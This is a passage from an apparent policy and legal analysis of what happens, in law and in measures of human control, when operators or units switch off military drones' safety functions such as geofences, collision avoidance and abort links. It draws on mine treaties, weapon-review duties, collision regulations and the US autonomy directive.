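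Most of these verdicts depend on four facts. The first is whether the operator knows the setting, which separates the deliberate override from the other two cases. The second is how predictable the drone is, which is why someone who values fixed limits objects even to the deliberate override. That objection weakens if the operator can suspend the geofence only for a minute or only within 500 m of the boundary. The third is whether the operator has time to intervene, which determines whether an accident remains a temporary loss of control. The fourth is whether a record lets others establish afterwards which of the three happened. The log also needs a reason that the operator had to choose or type, because a log of only who switched the geofence off and when would look the same for the deliberate override and the accident.

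People who trust operators and people who look to earlier decisions will usually agree that the drone is under control if all four facts are favourable, and hardly anyone will think so if all four are unfavourable. Most of the dispute is therefore about informed, deliberate overrides, where people disagree about who should make the final decision.

### Putting a number on control

Several recent papers try to replace such verdicts with a score. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, deal with cyber weapons, but their five measures would also fit drones. They score from 0 to 1 how well the state using the weapon understands it (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit what it did (A). The total is

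score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

A weapon has to reach a threshold that rises with the chance that a target is civilian. Let π be that chance for the most civilian-looking target, and let R be the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Then

threshold = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

With R at 15 and π at 0.85, the threshold is 0.875, and for wholly civilian targets it is 0.98. Oddly, a weapon with perfect scores would pass even for wholly civilian targets, although no amount of control makes it lawful to attack a hospital as such.

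Eleven past cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and an invented, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91. The low scores hold up well, because each of the eleven operations falls short on all five measures and no choice of weights would bring it up to the threshold. The invented system's pass does not hold up, because three copies of a language model that scored the same cases independently gave it 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold.

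Nayak and colleagues call their weights "illustrative, not fitted". They gave overriding the most weight because EU law and ICRC guidance stress the ability to stop a system. They found no published study that had asked experts to weigh these five measures, and they designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts but did not hold it. Varying the weight on overriding from 0.15 to 0.45 moved the threshold only between 0.86 and 0.89 at the same π. The threshold therefore depends little on that weight, though this doesn't show that it is correct.

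A weighted total can also hide a serious weakness. In the paper's example, a weapon with full marks on everything except overriding, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 overall and passes. The paper therefore requires a separate check of each measure. The scoring would also miss the unit-wide geofence, because a weapon earns marks for understanding if documents describe its behaviour before use. The unit's workshop could have documented the setting perfectly while the soldier launching the drone knew nothing about it.

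Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, uses the lowest of six measures as the score instead of averaging them. The measures include how closely the software's interpretation of an order matches what the operator meant, how much a correction changes the software's behaviour, and how recently the operator and machine compared their information about the situation. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, below 0.6 the drones may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they enter a preset safe state. In an invented mission with eight surveillance drones, false sensor data lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.58, and the commander's corrections raise it to 0.86.

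Using the minimum makes sense for safety functions, because good training doesn't make up for a failed abort command. But Sahoo chose the thresholds, and the mission shows only that the arithmetic works. A missing geofence would lower the score only if its status were among the things the operator and the software compare. One of the proposals, which needs no score, is to periodically send the drone a small, harmless correction to see whether it responds. A crew could test an abort link or a geofence command similarly.

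*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, combines 18 measures in four groups, with equal weights by default. Its developers state that the weights "are not empirically calibrated". They call equal weighting neutral, but it is also a judgement that accountability matters as much as recovery from failure. They sensibly advise publishing the separate scores and testing whether the ranking of systems changes under at least three sets of weights.

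The closest thing to an empirical basis comes from cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares measures of how people drive partly automated cars with how much control they feel they have. Earlier work relied mainly on narrative descriptions, according to the paper. The results suggest that infrequent, explicit handovers between car and driver encourage drivers to disengage until the car prompts them, while continuous interaction helps them feel that the car's behaviour is their own. This supports designs that keep a drone operator involved. However, the study doesn't provide weights for a score, and a feeling of control can mislead, as the Patriot crews' trust in their system did.

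So none of these weights or thresholds is based on evidence about which drones stayed under control. Researchers could match logs of settings with what happened afterwards to find out how well an operator's knowledge or the time available predicts an unintended engagement. They couldn't use the logs to determine how much weight to give a reliable abort compared with a good audit trail, because that is partly a value judgement. A reviewer will learn more from the separate answers than from the total, starting with whether the person who launched the drone knew which safety functions were off.

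## What existing law requires when a safety function is switched off

No treaty deals specifically with the safety functions of military drones. The rules that apply depend mainly on what the drone is doing. In an attack it is a weapon, and the law of armed conflict limits how its crew may use it. On a test run or a supply trip it is an aircraft or a vessel, and the rules that protect other traffic apply. Most states must also check that an armed drone is lawful before using it. The closest precedents are two older treaties on mines, which require a fail-safe.

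### Mines that must become harmless

In 1907 governments thought it impossible to ban sea mines, so they tried to limit the danger to merchant ships. Article 1 of the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids laying an unanchored contact mine unless it becomes harmless within one hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

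The hour starts when control ends, so the rule works much like a lost-link timer, but it doesn't cover drones. A contact mine doesn't steer, and it explodes when a ship touches it. A one-way attack boat is more like a torpedo, but torpedoes normally travel under water, and no state seems to have applied the rule to surface drones. The convention also applies only if every country fighting is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of how states have used sea mines, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

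Copying the one-hour limit for drifting mines would not work well for drones. A mine drifting in a 1 m/s current moves 3.6 km in an hour, while a drone boat that keeps going at 15 m/s covers 54 km. The Russian V2U flies for an hour at most, so it would meet the limit in the air without any fail-safe, but an unexploded warhead on the ground would still be in breach of it the next day.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets maximum failure rates. It has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty-status page, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Its strictest rules cover anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery or aircraft. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000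 still works after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines never self-destruct, the back-up may therefore fail in only one of them.

The protocol also allows human precautions to replace the fail-safe. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these features if they mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. The duty is weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which states must fit with self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

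None of this covers an ordinary attack drone. The protocol applies to use on land and excludes anti-ship mines. It defines a mine as a munition that is placed on or near the ground or another surface and is set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone flying at a target hasn't been placed on or near a surface. The definition might fit a drone that lands beside a road and explodes by itself when a vehicle passes, but not one that explodes on the command of an operator watching through its camera. Even if the drone explodes by itself, the failure rates would not apply if it was meant for vehicles. Mines dropped by a drone are easier to classify, because the protocol covers mines dropped from aircraft.

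### When a changed setting needs a new weapon review

The main duty to review weapons is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States and Israel are not parties but still review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

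The duty to review may not cover an unarmed drone. Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and includes surveillance systems that provide information for choosing targets. Software that a vessel uses only for navigation doesn't qualify. A reconnaissance boat that finds targets for missiles may therefore need a review, while a supply boat probably doesn't, whatever its collision-avoidance setting.

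The treaty does not define "new". The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, an extract from its 2006 guide to these reviews, counts as new weapons that a state modifies after reviewing them, and also covers modifications made in the field. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of any new or "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. Buchan also asks whether the change is material. In his view, software that defends a country's own networks becomes new if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not a legally material change.

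The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* describes a three-stage approach in which reviewers advise the designers, decide whether the weapon is lawful, and monitor it during use. Buchan rejects continuous review, but the two views overlap, because somebody has to monitor a weapon to notice that it has changed materially.

Software makes weapons harder to review because they can change after approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a state should review a weapon again when an update or retraining changes its behaviour, because the weapon in use is no longer the one the reviewers approved. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* takes a similar view of updates that alter how a system selects or engages targets, but calls the threshold for a new review unsettled. The chambers' barristers offer advice to arms makers, so they have an interest in recommending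 early legal help.

Flipping a switch that reviewers knew about doesn't modify the weapon, because the switch was part of what they approved. The case is harder if they assumed it would stay on. A sensible test is whether the setting changes something the review had to examine. The factors listed in the ICRC guide include the reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, whether its effects can be limited in time or space, and the risk to civilians after it has served its purpose. The test gives roughly these results for drones.

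| Change of setting | What it alters | New review needed if reviewers assumed the old setting? |
|---|---|---|
| The interlock that waits for the operator's consent is off | Whether a person selects the target | Yes, because the drone becomes an autonomous weapon |
| A V2U's time limit rises from ten minutes to an hour | The area it can reach, which becomes 36 times larger | Probably |
| Self-destruction is off | The danger from warheads that fail to explode | Probably |
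| Collision avoidance is off on the way to the target | The risk of an accident before the attack | Only if the approval relied on it, for example over a town |

The ICRC's commentary on the treaty limits a state's duty to the weapon's normal or expected use. The state doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse, so one operator's mistake in a menu doesn't show that the review was faulty. But if 40 crews out of 50 switch off the same function, using the weapon without it has become normal. The guide calls for a new review when new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects comes to light, and a log of settings could provide that evidence.

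### Every configuration, a range or the default

Reviewing every configuration is the most thorough approach, but it becomes impractical as the number of switches grows. A drone with ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, configurations. At one working day each, the review would take about four years, and most of that work would be wasted on combinations that make no sense and that no unit would use.

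Reviewing only the default settings takes the least effort, and it is adequate if nobody can change them or if the approval forbids changing them. Otherwise the approval may cover a configuration that units rarely use. The state could then cite a completed legal review even though no lawyer had considered the settings in use when the drone killed someone.

The third approach is to approve a range of settings. Reviewers might accept any time limit up to 20 minutes, let operators suspend collision avoidance outside towns, and never allow the minimum arming distance to fall below 100 m. They would then examine the least protective settings in that range. This works only if they also check for settings that interact, as Watchkeeper's override did with its touchdown test. With ten switches, checking the default, each function off alone and every pair off together takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 checks.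 These would still miss problems that appear only with three or more functions off, but 56 checks are manageable and would probably find most of the serious problems.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, though it doesn't apply to systems built solely for military use. Under the act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the act's requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that such a change makes a high-risk system legally new, so the maker needs a fresh assessment. A change to the system's intended purpose has the same effect. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a new override or stop procedure among the changes that can matter, and notes that the act treats changes determined in advance separately. A weapon review could likewise approve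 planned settings once and be reopened for any others.

Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, suggest a similar approach in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. One overarching review would cover a base system, and lawyers in the theatre of war would review modifications. They are concerned about speed, since an enemy who disguises tanks with tyres may force a software update within hours. Buchan accepts that Article 36 lets commanders and their legal advisers carry out reviews, but doubts that they always have the technical knowledge to review AI systems. A range approved in advance would leave them less to decide in the field.

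According to the ICRC guide, reviewers can require changes to a weapon before approving it, or attach conditions that go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. For a safety switch, that means either a lock or an order not to touch it. An order leaves a crew able to use the switch when a sensor fails, but the technicians who load the mission file may never have read the order. Under the guide, a state that buys weapons may not simply rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. A country that receives donated drones must therefore find out for itself which settings its own crews will use. Outsiders can seldom check whether states do this, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

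### Switching a function off during an attack

The most important rules on attacks are also in Additional Protocol I, and they largely bind states outside the treaty too, as customary law. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Among other things, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians when choosing weapons and methods.

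The 1996 mines protocol defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states apply the same definition to Additional Protocol I. The mines protocol also requires states to consider alternatives, and for a drone, one alternative is usually to leave the safety function on.

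No rule requires a drone to have collision avoidance, a geofence or an abort command. Shells and unguided rockets have none of them. Switching a function off breaks the law of armed conflict only if it causes a breach of one of the duties above, and it can make those duties either easier or harder to meet.

Suppose a crew wants to hit a rocket launcher parked near a row of houses. In one attack out of ten, smoke would make the drone's collision avoidance swerve into the houses, where the drone would kill two people on average. That is 0.2 expected deaths per attack. With collision avoidance off, the drone would hit a power line in one attack out of 50 and fall into an empty-looking street, where it would kill one person on average, so expected deaths fall to 0.02 per attack. If the crew knows this and nothing else differs, switching the function off is the better precaution, and the duty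 to minimise harm may require it. The same reasoning applies to a self-destruct function that would go off above a crowded market, or a geofence that a false satellite signal has shifted.

The numbers change if the launcher is in open country and the route crosses a town, because the swerve then harms nobody and the power lines are above people's heads. The crew should then keep collision avoidance on until the drone has passed the town, if the software allows it. If the software has only one switch for the whole flight, the commander may have to choose another route or weapon.

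Lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality rule covers accidents on the way to a target. Some would count every death expected from the attack, including deaths from a malfunction or crash. Others apply the rule only to harm from attacking the intended target. The practical difference may be small, because Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations generally, including flights by reconnaissance drones that attack nothing.

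Switching off a safety function is most likely to make an attack indiscriminate if that function was the only thing directing the attack at a military objective. Suppose a drone searches a town for vehicles by itself, its software can't distinguish an army truck from a delivery van, and no operator confirms the target. A geofence around a military depot might limit the drone to lawful targets, but if the crew switches it off, nothing directs the drone at a military objective. Using the same drone with the same settings might be lawful over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships sail. The result also changes if an operator confirms each target, because the operator then directs each attack. But staff had checked what the blast would do to the surroundings only inside the geofence, so the operator still has to judge this for targets outside it.

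An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Britain has declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Someone who has launched a V2U drone without a receiver cannot do this, but the duty to choose suitable means before the attack still applies. If civilians may turn up and the crew also has drones with a working abort link that are just as likely to succeed, choosing one without a receiver is hard to justify. Heavy jamming would make that choice reasonable, but the crew would then have to set narrower limits on area, time and target before launch.

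Commanders usually have to decide with incomplete information, and courts judge them on what was reasonably available to them at the time. This standard helps a crew that sincerely believed the geofence was on. It helps less if they could have checked the setting on a screen in ten seconds, because checking was then a feasible precaution that they failed to take. If they were in a trench under fire and no display showed the drone's actual state, the failure may lie with whoever supplied the equipment.

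The law differs slightly for drone boats. Additional Protocol I's detailed rules on attacks cover warfare at sea only if it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For operations at sea or in the air generally, Article 57 requires "reasonable" precautions to avoid civilian losses, a slightly weaker word than "feasible".

### Due regard for civil aircraft

None of the four known accidents with a safety function off or overridden happened during an attack, so the rules on traffic matter more for them than the rules on attacks. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, excludes military aircraft from most of its rules. But Article 3(d) requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their own military, customs and police aircraft.

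The duty falls on the authority that writes the regulations, and the treaty doesn't require any particular equipment. A state can meet the duty by closing the airspace to other traffic, watching the area with ground radar, sending an observer in a second aircraft or fitting the drone with collision avoidance. If the regulations rely on collision avoidance, nobody should be able to switch it off without putting one of the other measures in place. A regulation that doesn't specify who may switch it off, or when, seems a weak way of showing due regard.

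In practice, the main sanction is often being refused access to airspace. The University of Queensland's *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list* describes a decision against a military aircraft, partly because authorities could not clear it to fly in European airspace. One problem was that it lacked the required onboard system to sense and avoid other aircraft. A drone that flies with such a system switched off poses the same risk, and an aviation authority may not know it is off unless the armed force has to report the setting.

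The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a more direct rule for aircraft passing through international straits such as Hormuz. Military aircraft "normally" comply with civil safety measures and must always fly with due regard for the safety of navigation. The Chicago Convention does not restrict the freedom of action of states involved in a war, so its Article 3(d) may offer little protection where drones are most numerous. Civil airliners are still protected as civilian objects.

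The treaty duty of due regard for other aircraft has little bearing on the Watchkeeper crashes, because the danger came from the drone's landing logic and no other aircraft was near. Military airworthiness rules and flying orders governed that risk. A state can therefore comply with its treaty duties to other traffic and still fly a drone that regularly crashes on the runway.

### Collision rules and lookout at sea

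The rules at sea are much more specific. The 1972 international collision regulations apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters navigable by seagoing vessels, and warships have no general exemption. A state may excuse warships from details such as the position of their lights if their construction makes full compliance impossible. Many American harbours, including Baltimore's, come under separate inland rules, but these are the same in the respects that matter here.

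Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 6 requires a speed at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. Under Rule 2, nothing in the rules excuses the vessel, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of failing to follow the rules or to take any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires.

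It is unclear whether a camera satisfies the lookout requirement in Rule 5. A strict reading requires a person to look and listen, while a more permissive one allows a remote operator to do so with cameras and a microphone. Some lawyers would also accept software that performs as well as a person. None of these readings makes automatic collision avoidance compulsory. But if a boat relies on software for its lookout, switching off detection leaves it without one unless somebody in a chase boat or at a screen takes over.

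Rule 6 then requires the boat to slow down. In the earlier example, relying on a supervisor instead of the software cut the boat's highest safe speed from 15.9 to 10.5 m/s. A crew that switches the software off and continues at 15 m/s is no longer travelling at a safe speed. This may be the clearest legal consequence of switching off a flight-safety function at sea. Anyone who knows the sensor range, the delay and the boat's braking performance can calculate the new safe speed.

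Investigators hold government crews to the lookout rule. In August 2022, a US Coast Guard cutter with 21 people aboard collided with a small boat about four miles off Puerto Rico. Marine Link's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) reported that the NTSB attributed the fatal collision to both vessels' failure to keep a proper lookout. The NTSB's *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) also examined how difficult small vessels are to detect with radar. A drone boat relying on radar alone would have the same problem. The rule covers every vessel, so the rower in Baltimore also had a duty to keep a lookout, but that does not relieve a test crew of its own duty.

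It is still unsettled whether the smallest drone boats are "vessels". The regulations define a vessel as any craft used, or capable of being used, as transportation on water. A boat that carries cargo or a warhead seems to qualify, while a small sensor platform that drifts with the current may not. The cautious assumption is that every drone boat is a vessel, because a drone boat is as hard to avoid as any other craft.

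The law of the sea requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. McLaughlin (2021) uses this definition to ask whether an autonomous naval craft can be a warship. It can if someone on shore can count as the commander and the remote operators as the crew. Warship status affects immunity from other states' jurisdiction and some rights in war, but not the duty to keep a lookout, which applies to all vessels, including warships.

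### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

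The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships wouldn't have applied to any of the drone boats in the known accidents. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and a 16-foot boat is far below the threshold. The advanced draft also excluded warships (Friedman, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2026).

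The code may still influence naval practice because it gives the master overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. Friedman sees a contradiction in it, since it defines an autonomous ship as one that works without human assistance but also requires human oversight. Some contradiction of this kind is probably unavoidable for a drone boat, because software can steer it but an operator or commander still has to know whether the software is on.

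### Who answers for the setting

A person who breaks the law of armed conflict doesn't necessarily commit a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers people who intentionally direct attacks against civilians or who launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. In general, the person must mean the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Bemba case in 2009, judges at the court read this as requiring near certainty, so recklessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with attackers in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, accepting that a reckless attack on civilians could be a wilful one.

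Picking the wrong menu item is therefore not a war crime under either approach. An operator who deliberately switches off a target limit over a town, not caring who dies, might have been guilty under the tribunal's standard but could avoid conviction under the court's. National military law can also punish negligence. American service members, for instance, can be charged with negligent dereliction of duty, which requires no intent to harm anyone.

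Commanders may be held responsible for their own orders or for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, they are responsible for subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If a soldier launches a drone in good faith without knowing that its geofence is off, the soldier has committed no crime, so the commander is responsible only for their own decisions, such as approving the mission file.

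The commander's own knowledge may be easier to establish because the commander sees many flights. Suppose that each flight with the geofence off has a 5 percent chance of killing civilians unlawfully. An operator who launches one drone will probably not cause such deaths. For a commander who sends out 40, the chance that at least one flight kills civilians unlawfully is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent, and for 100 drones it is over 99 percent. At those odds, the deaths look like something that will happen in the ordinary course of events. A defence lawyer would reply that each attack must be judged separately, and no court seems to have decided the point for weapon settings.

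States have broader responsibility than individuals. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if it violates the rules. A claimant doesn't have to identify the guilty operator but must still show that the state broke a rule. A failure to take precautions can be easier to show than an unlawful attack on the wrong target, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not break any rule. Governments often settle without admitting liability, as the United States did after its cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

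The table applies this to the three ways of losing a geofence described in the discussion of human control. In each hypothetical case, the drone then kills civilians outside the boundary.

| How the geofence went off | Operator | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, after the operator looked at the ground | No war crime if the target was an honest mistake, but possible discipline for exceeding the order | Answers if earlier crossings were known and tolerated, and crimes resulted | Responsible if the operator skipped a feasible check |
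| By accident | Possible discipline for carelessness | Possible discipline for poor training or a missing pre-launch check | Probably responsible if a check was feasible |
| Across the unit, without the launcher's knowledge | Probably nothing, if the screen gave no sign | The main candidate, if the commander approved the file or ignored warnings | Probably responsible, since planners could have adjusted the mission |

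Manufacturers are harder to hold liable. The law of armed conflict binds states and individuals, so a company can't violate it as a party to the conflict can, although its managers may be criminally liable for knowingly helping with a violation. Victims can sue over a defective product, but American courts have given arms makers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter blamed his death on an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor can't be liable under state law for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

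The inquiry into the first Watchkeeper crash found that the manufacturer had given too little information about the override. Under the last condition of the American test, a company that knew an override had a dangerous side effect and did not disclose it would lose this defence. A company that had not noticed the side effect could keep the defence, which gives companies little incentive to look for such effects. Companies have broader protection in combat. When relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the companies behind the Vincennes's Aegis combat system, a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from wartime combat.

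During tests, a manufacturer may also be the operator. A company ran the boat in Baltimore, and the manufacturer's crew flew the first Watchkeeper that crashed. A manufacturer acting as operator has the same duties as any other operator, including keeping a lookout at sea, and can't argue that the customer misused its product. A contract should therefore specify who sets the safety functions during a trial and who checks them.

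### Proving why a function was off

A log entry showing that a geofence was disabled could reflect a deliberate choice, a slip, a technician's mission file or a software fault. To prove intent, a prosecutor has to connect the entry to a person who understood what it meant. Useful evidence includes the messages on the operator's screen, training records, the mission order and what the operator did next. Someone who switched a function off by mistake would normally restore it on seeing a warning, so continuing for ten minutes without restoring it suggests a deliberate choice.

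A series of flights can rule out explanations that a single flight can't. Suppose that operators make the menu mistake once in 100 flights, and the log shows the geofence off in 5 of a unit's 50 flights. By chance alone, this would happen to about one unit in 7,000. But the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, and a single faulty mission file could produce all five, which would suggest an error in a workshop. The log would show that the cause was more than bad luck, but investigators would still have to find out who knew that the geofence was off.

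Explicit instructions, such as the target list that Ukrainian officials reported in the code of the Zaporizhzhia drones, are better evidence than missing protections. If a list includes civilian objects that serve no military purpose, somebody put them there, and a prosecutor can ask who did it and on whose orders. A missing geofence gives no such clue, because nobody has to write anything to leave one out. Even with a list, investigators would have to show that the type of object had no military use at that place and that the person charged knew it.

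The state that used the drone usually holds the rest of the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Because Albania controlled the waters, the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. The court based Albania's duty to warn ships on "elementary considerations of humanity" and other general principles, since the 1907 convention applied only in wartime. If a state keeps logs of a drone's settings but refuses to release them, a court might similarly draw conclusions from the other evidence. A criminal court can't do this as freely when trying an individual, who may have no influence over what the ministry releases.

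Commanders can make intent less important by ordering a named person to check and sign for the drone's configuration before every launch. If the geofence was off contrary to the plan, that person either failed to check, signed for something untrue or was misled by the display. The first two are breaches of duty that a military court can punish without proof of intent to harm civilians, and a false signature is also evidence that the person knew the geofence was off. If the display was wrong, investigators turn to the people who designed, tested and approved it.

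## What US policy and the Geneva talks say about safety functions

Checking a drone's settings before launch helps only if somebody has decided which settings are acceptable. For armed drones, the documents that come closest to deciding this are the US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and a list of elements for a possible agreement, which 128 states adopted in Geneva in September 2026. The directive binds only the American military, and the Geneva elements are not binding. Both deal with attacks, so neither would have applied to the drones in the Baltimore, Channel Islands and Watchkeeper accidents, which were apparently all unarmed.

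### Limits of time and place

The Department of Defense directive requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon with autonomous functions will behave. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

This rule matters for time limits and geofences. Suppose a drone has a 20-minute limit, and after 19 minutes its software detects a vehicle two minutes' flight away. The drone must break off or request the operator's input. If the link is down, it must break off. If a technician has removed the time limit from the mission file, the drone attacks after 21 minutes, because the software has no other record of what the commander intended.

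The rule is less clear when the commander and operator want different things, as in the earlier example of an operator who suspends a geofence to follow a vehicle. The directive names both people but doesn't rank their intentions. The natural reading is that an engagement has to match what both intend, which would rule out the pursuit unless the commander had allowed for it. The directive doesn't require an order stating who may lift the geofence.

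This rule also doesn't cover what crews may switch off. A separate paragraph of the directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the "weapon system safety rules", which are safety guidance from a competent authority. If the guidance for a particular drone forbids flying it with the geofence off, a soldier who does so also breaches the directive. If the guidance doesn't mention the geofence, that paragraph adds only a general duty to take appropriate care.

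### Displays and switches

The directive is more specific about operator interfaces, which must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Switching off a function passes a task from the system to the operator, and the screen should show that. With collision avoidance off, for example, avoiding obstacles would become one of the operator's tasks. Checking whether a display shows who does each task is a better test than checking whether it has an on/off indicator, because an operator can read "collision avoidance: off" without realising that the warnings have stopped too.

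However, the stated purpose of these rules is to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, so a maker could argue that they don't cover the collision-avoidance display of an armed drone in transit. The directive also doesn't specify which functions an operator may turn off, whether two people must agree, or whether the function has to come back on by itself. The closest it comes to a rule on logs is requiring that relevant personnel be able to audit the weapon's technologies and data sources. It doesn't mention a record of every change of setting, which an investigator would want.

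The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, and the directive requires designers to make failures less likely and less harmful. If an operator picks the wrong menu option and the drone attacks the wrong target, that is therefore partly a design problem and not solely the operator's fault. But the directive only requires the risk to be acceptable while the weapon still does its job, not as low as possible, so a maker can defend a switch that adds some danger if the mission needs it.

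### Lost communications

The original 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost contact would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Officials left this requirement out of the 2023 revision, which has no rule on what a weapon must do when its link breaks. The revision mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure.

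Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may guide itself to a target that an operator selected. A drone that loses its link after the operator has marked a tank can therefore finish the attack without becoming an autonomous weapon. The operator may also select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. If the drone's instructions are to attack any tank of a certain model once the link drops, the software selects the target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon in that mode. It then normally needs approval from senior officials.

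The 2012 rule was stricter in one respect, because it also covered behaviour that nobody intended. If a drone's tracker jumps from the marked tank to another vehicle after the link fails, the drone has attacked something its operator never selected, and a design that allowed this would have broken the rule. Under the 2023 text, the same event is a failure that testing should have made acceptably rare. The directive gives no guidance on ordinary choices, such as whether a drone should return, loiter or destroy itself, beyond the limits of time and place.

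### Testing after a change

The directive requires testing of any change made to a weapon after its main operational trials, to ensure that the change has not degraded "critical safety features", a term it doesn't define. Testers must look for new "operating states", which describe the system's status. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of each new state, and possibly of the whole system if the way it moves between states has changed.

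A drone with three on/off safety functions has 2³ = 8 operating states. It can move from each state to seven others, which makes 56 possible moves, or 24 if only one switch can change at a time. Most of these moves are harmless, but the dangerous event in Channel Islands Harbor was a move of this kind, from being towed in neutral to running autonomously. Listing the possible moves would have been a good way to notice that a single message could trigger it.

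Using an existing switch doesn't change the system, so it doesn't trigger new tests, even if testers never tried that setting. Another provision partly covers this gap. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US forces in a region or a field such as transport, must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification and with the operators' training. If testers only flew an armed drone with its geofence on, sending it out with the geofence off is hard to reconcile with that duty. But these commanders are several levels above the crew and may never hear about the setting.

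### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second time.

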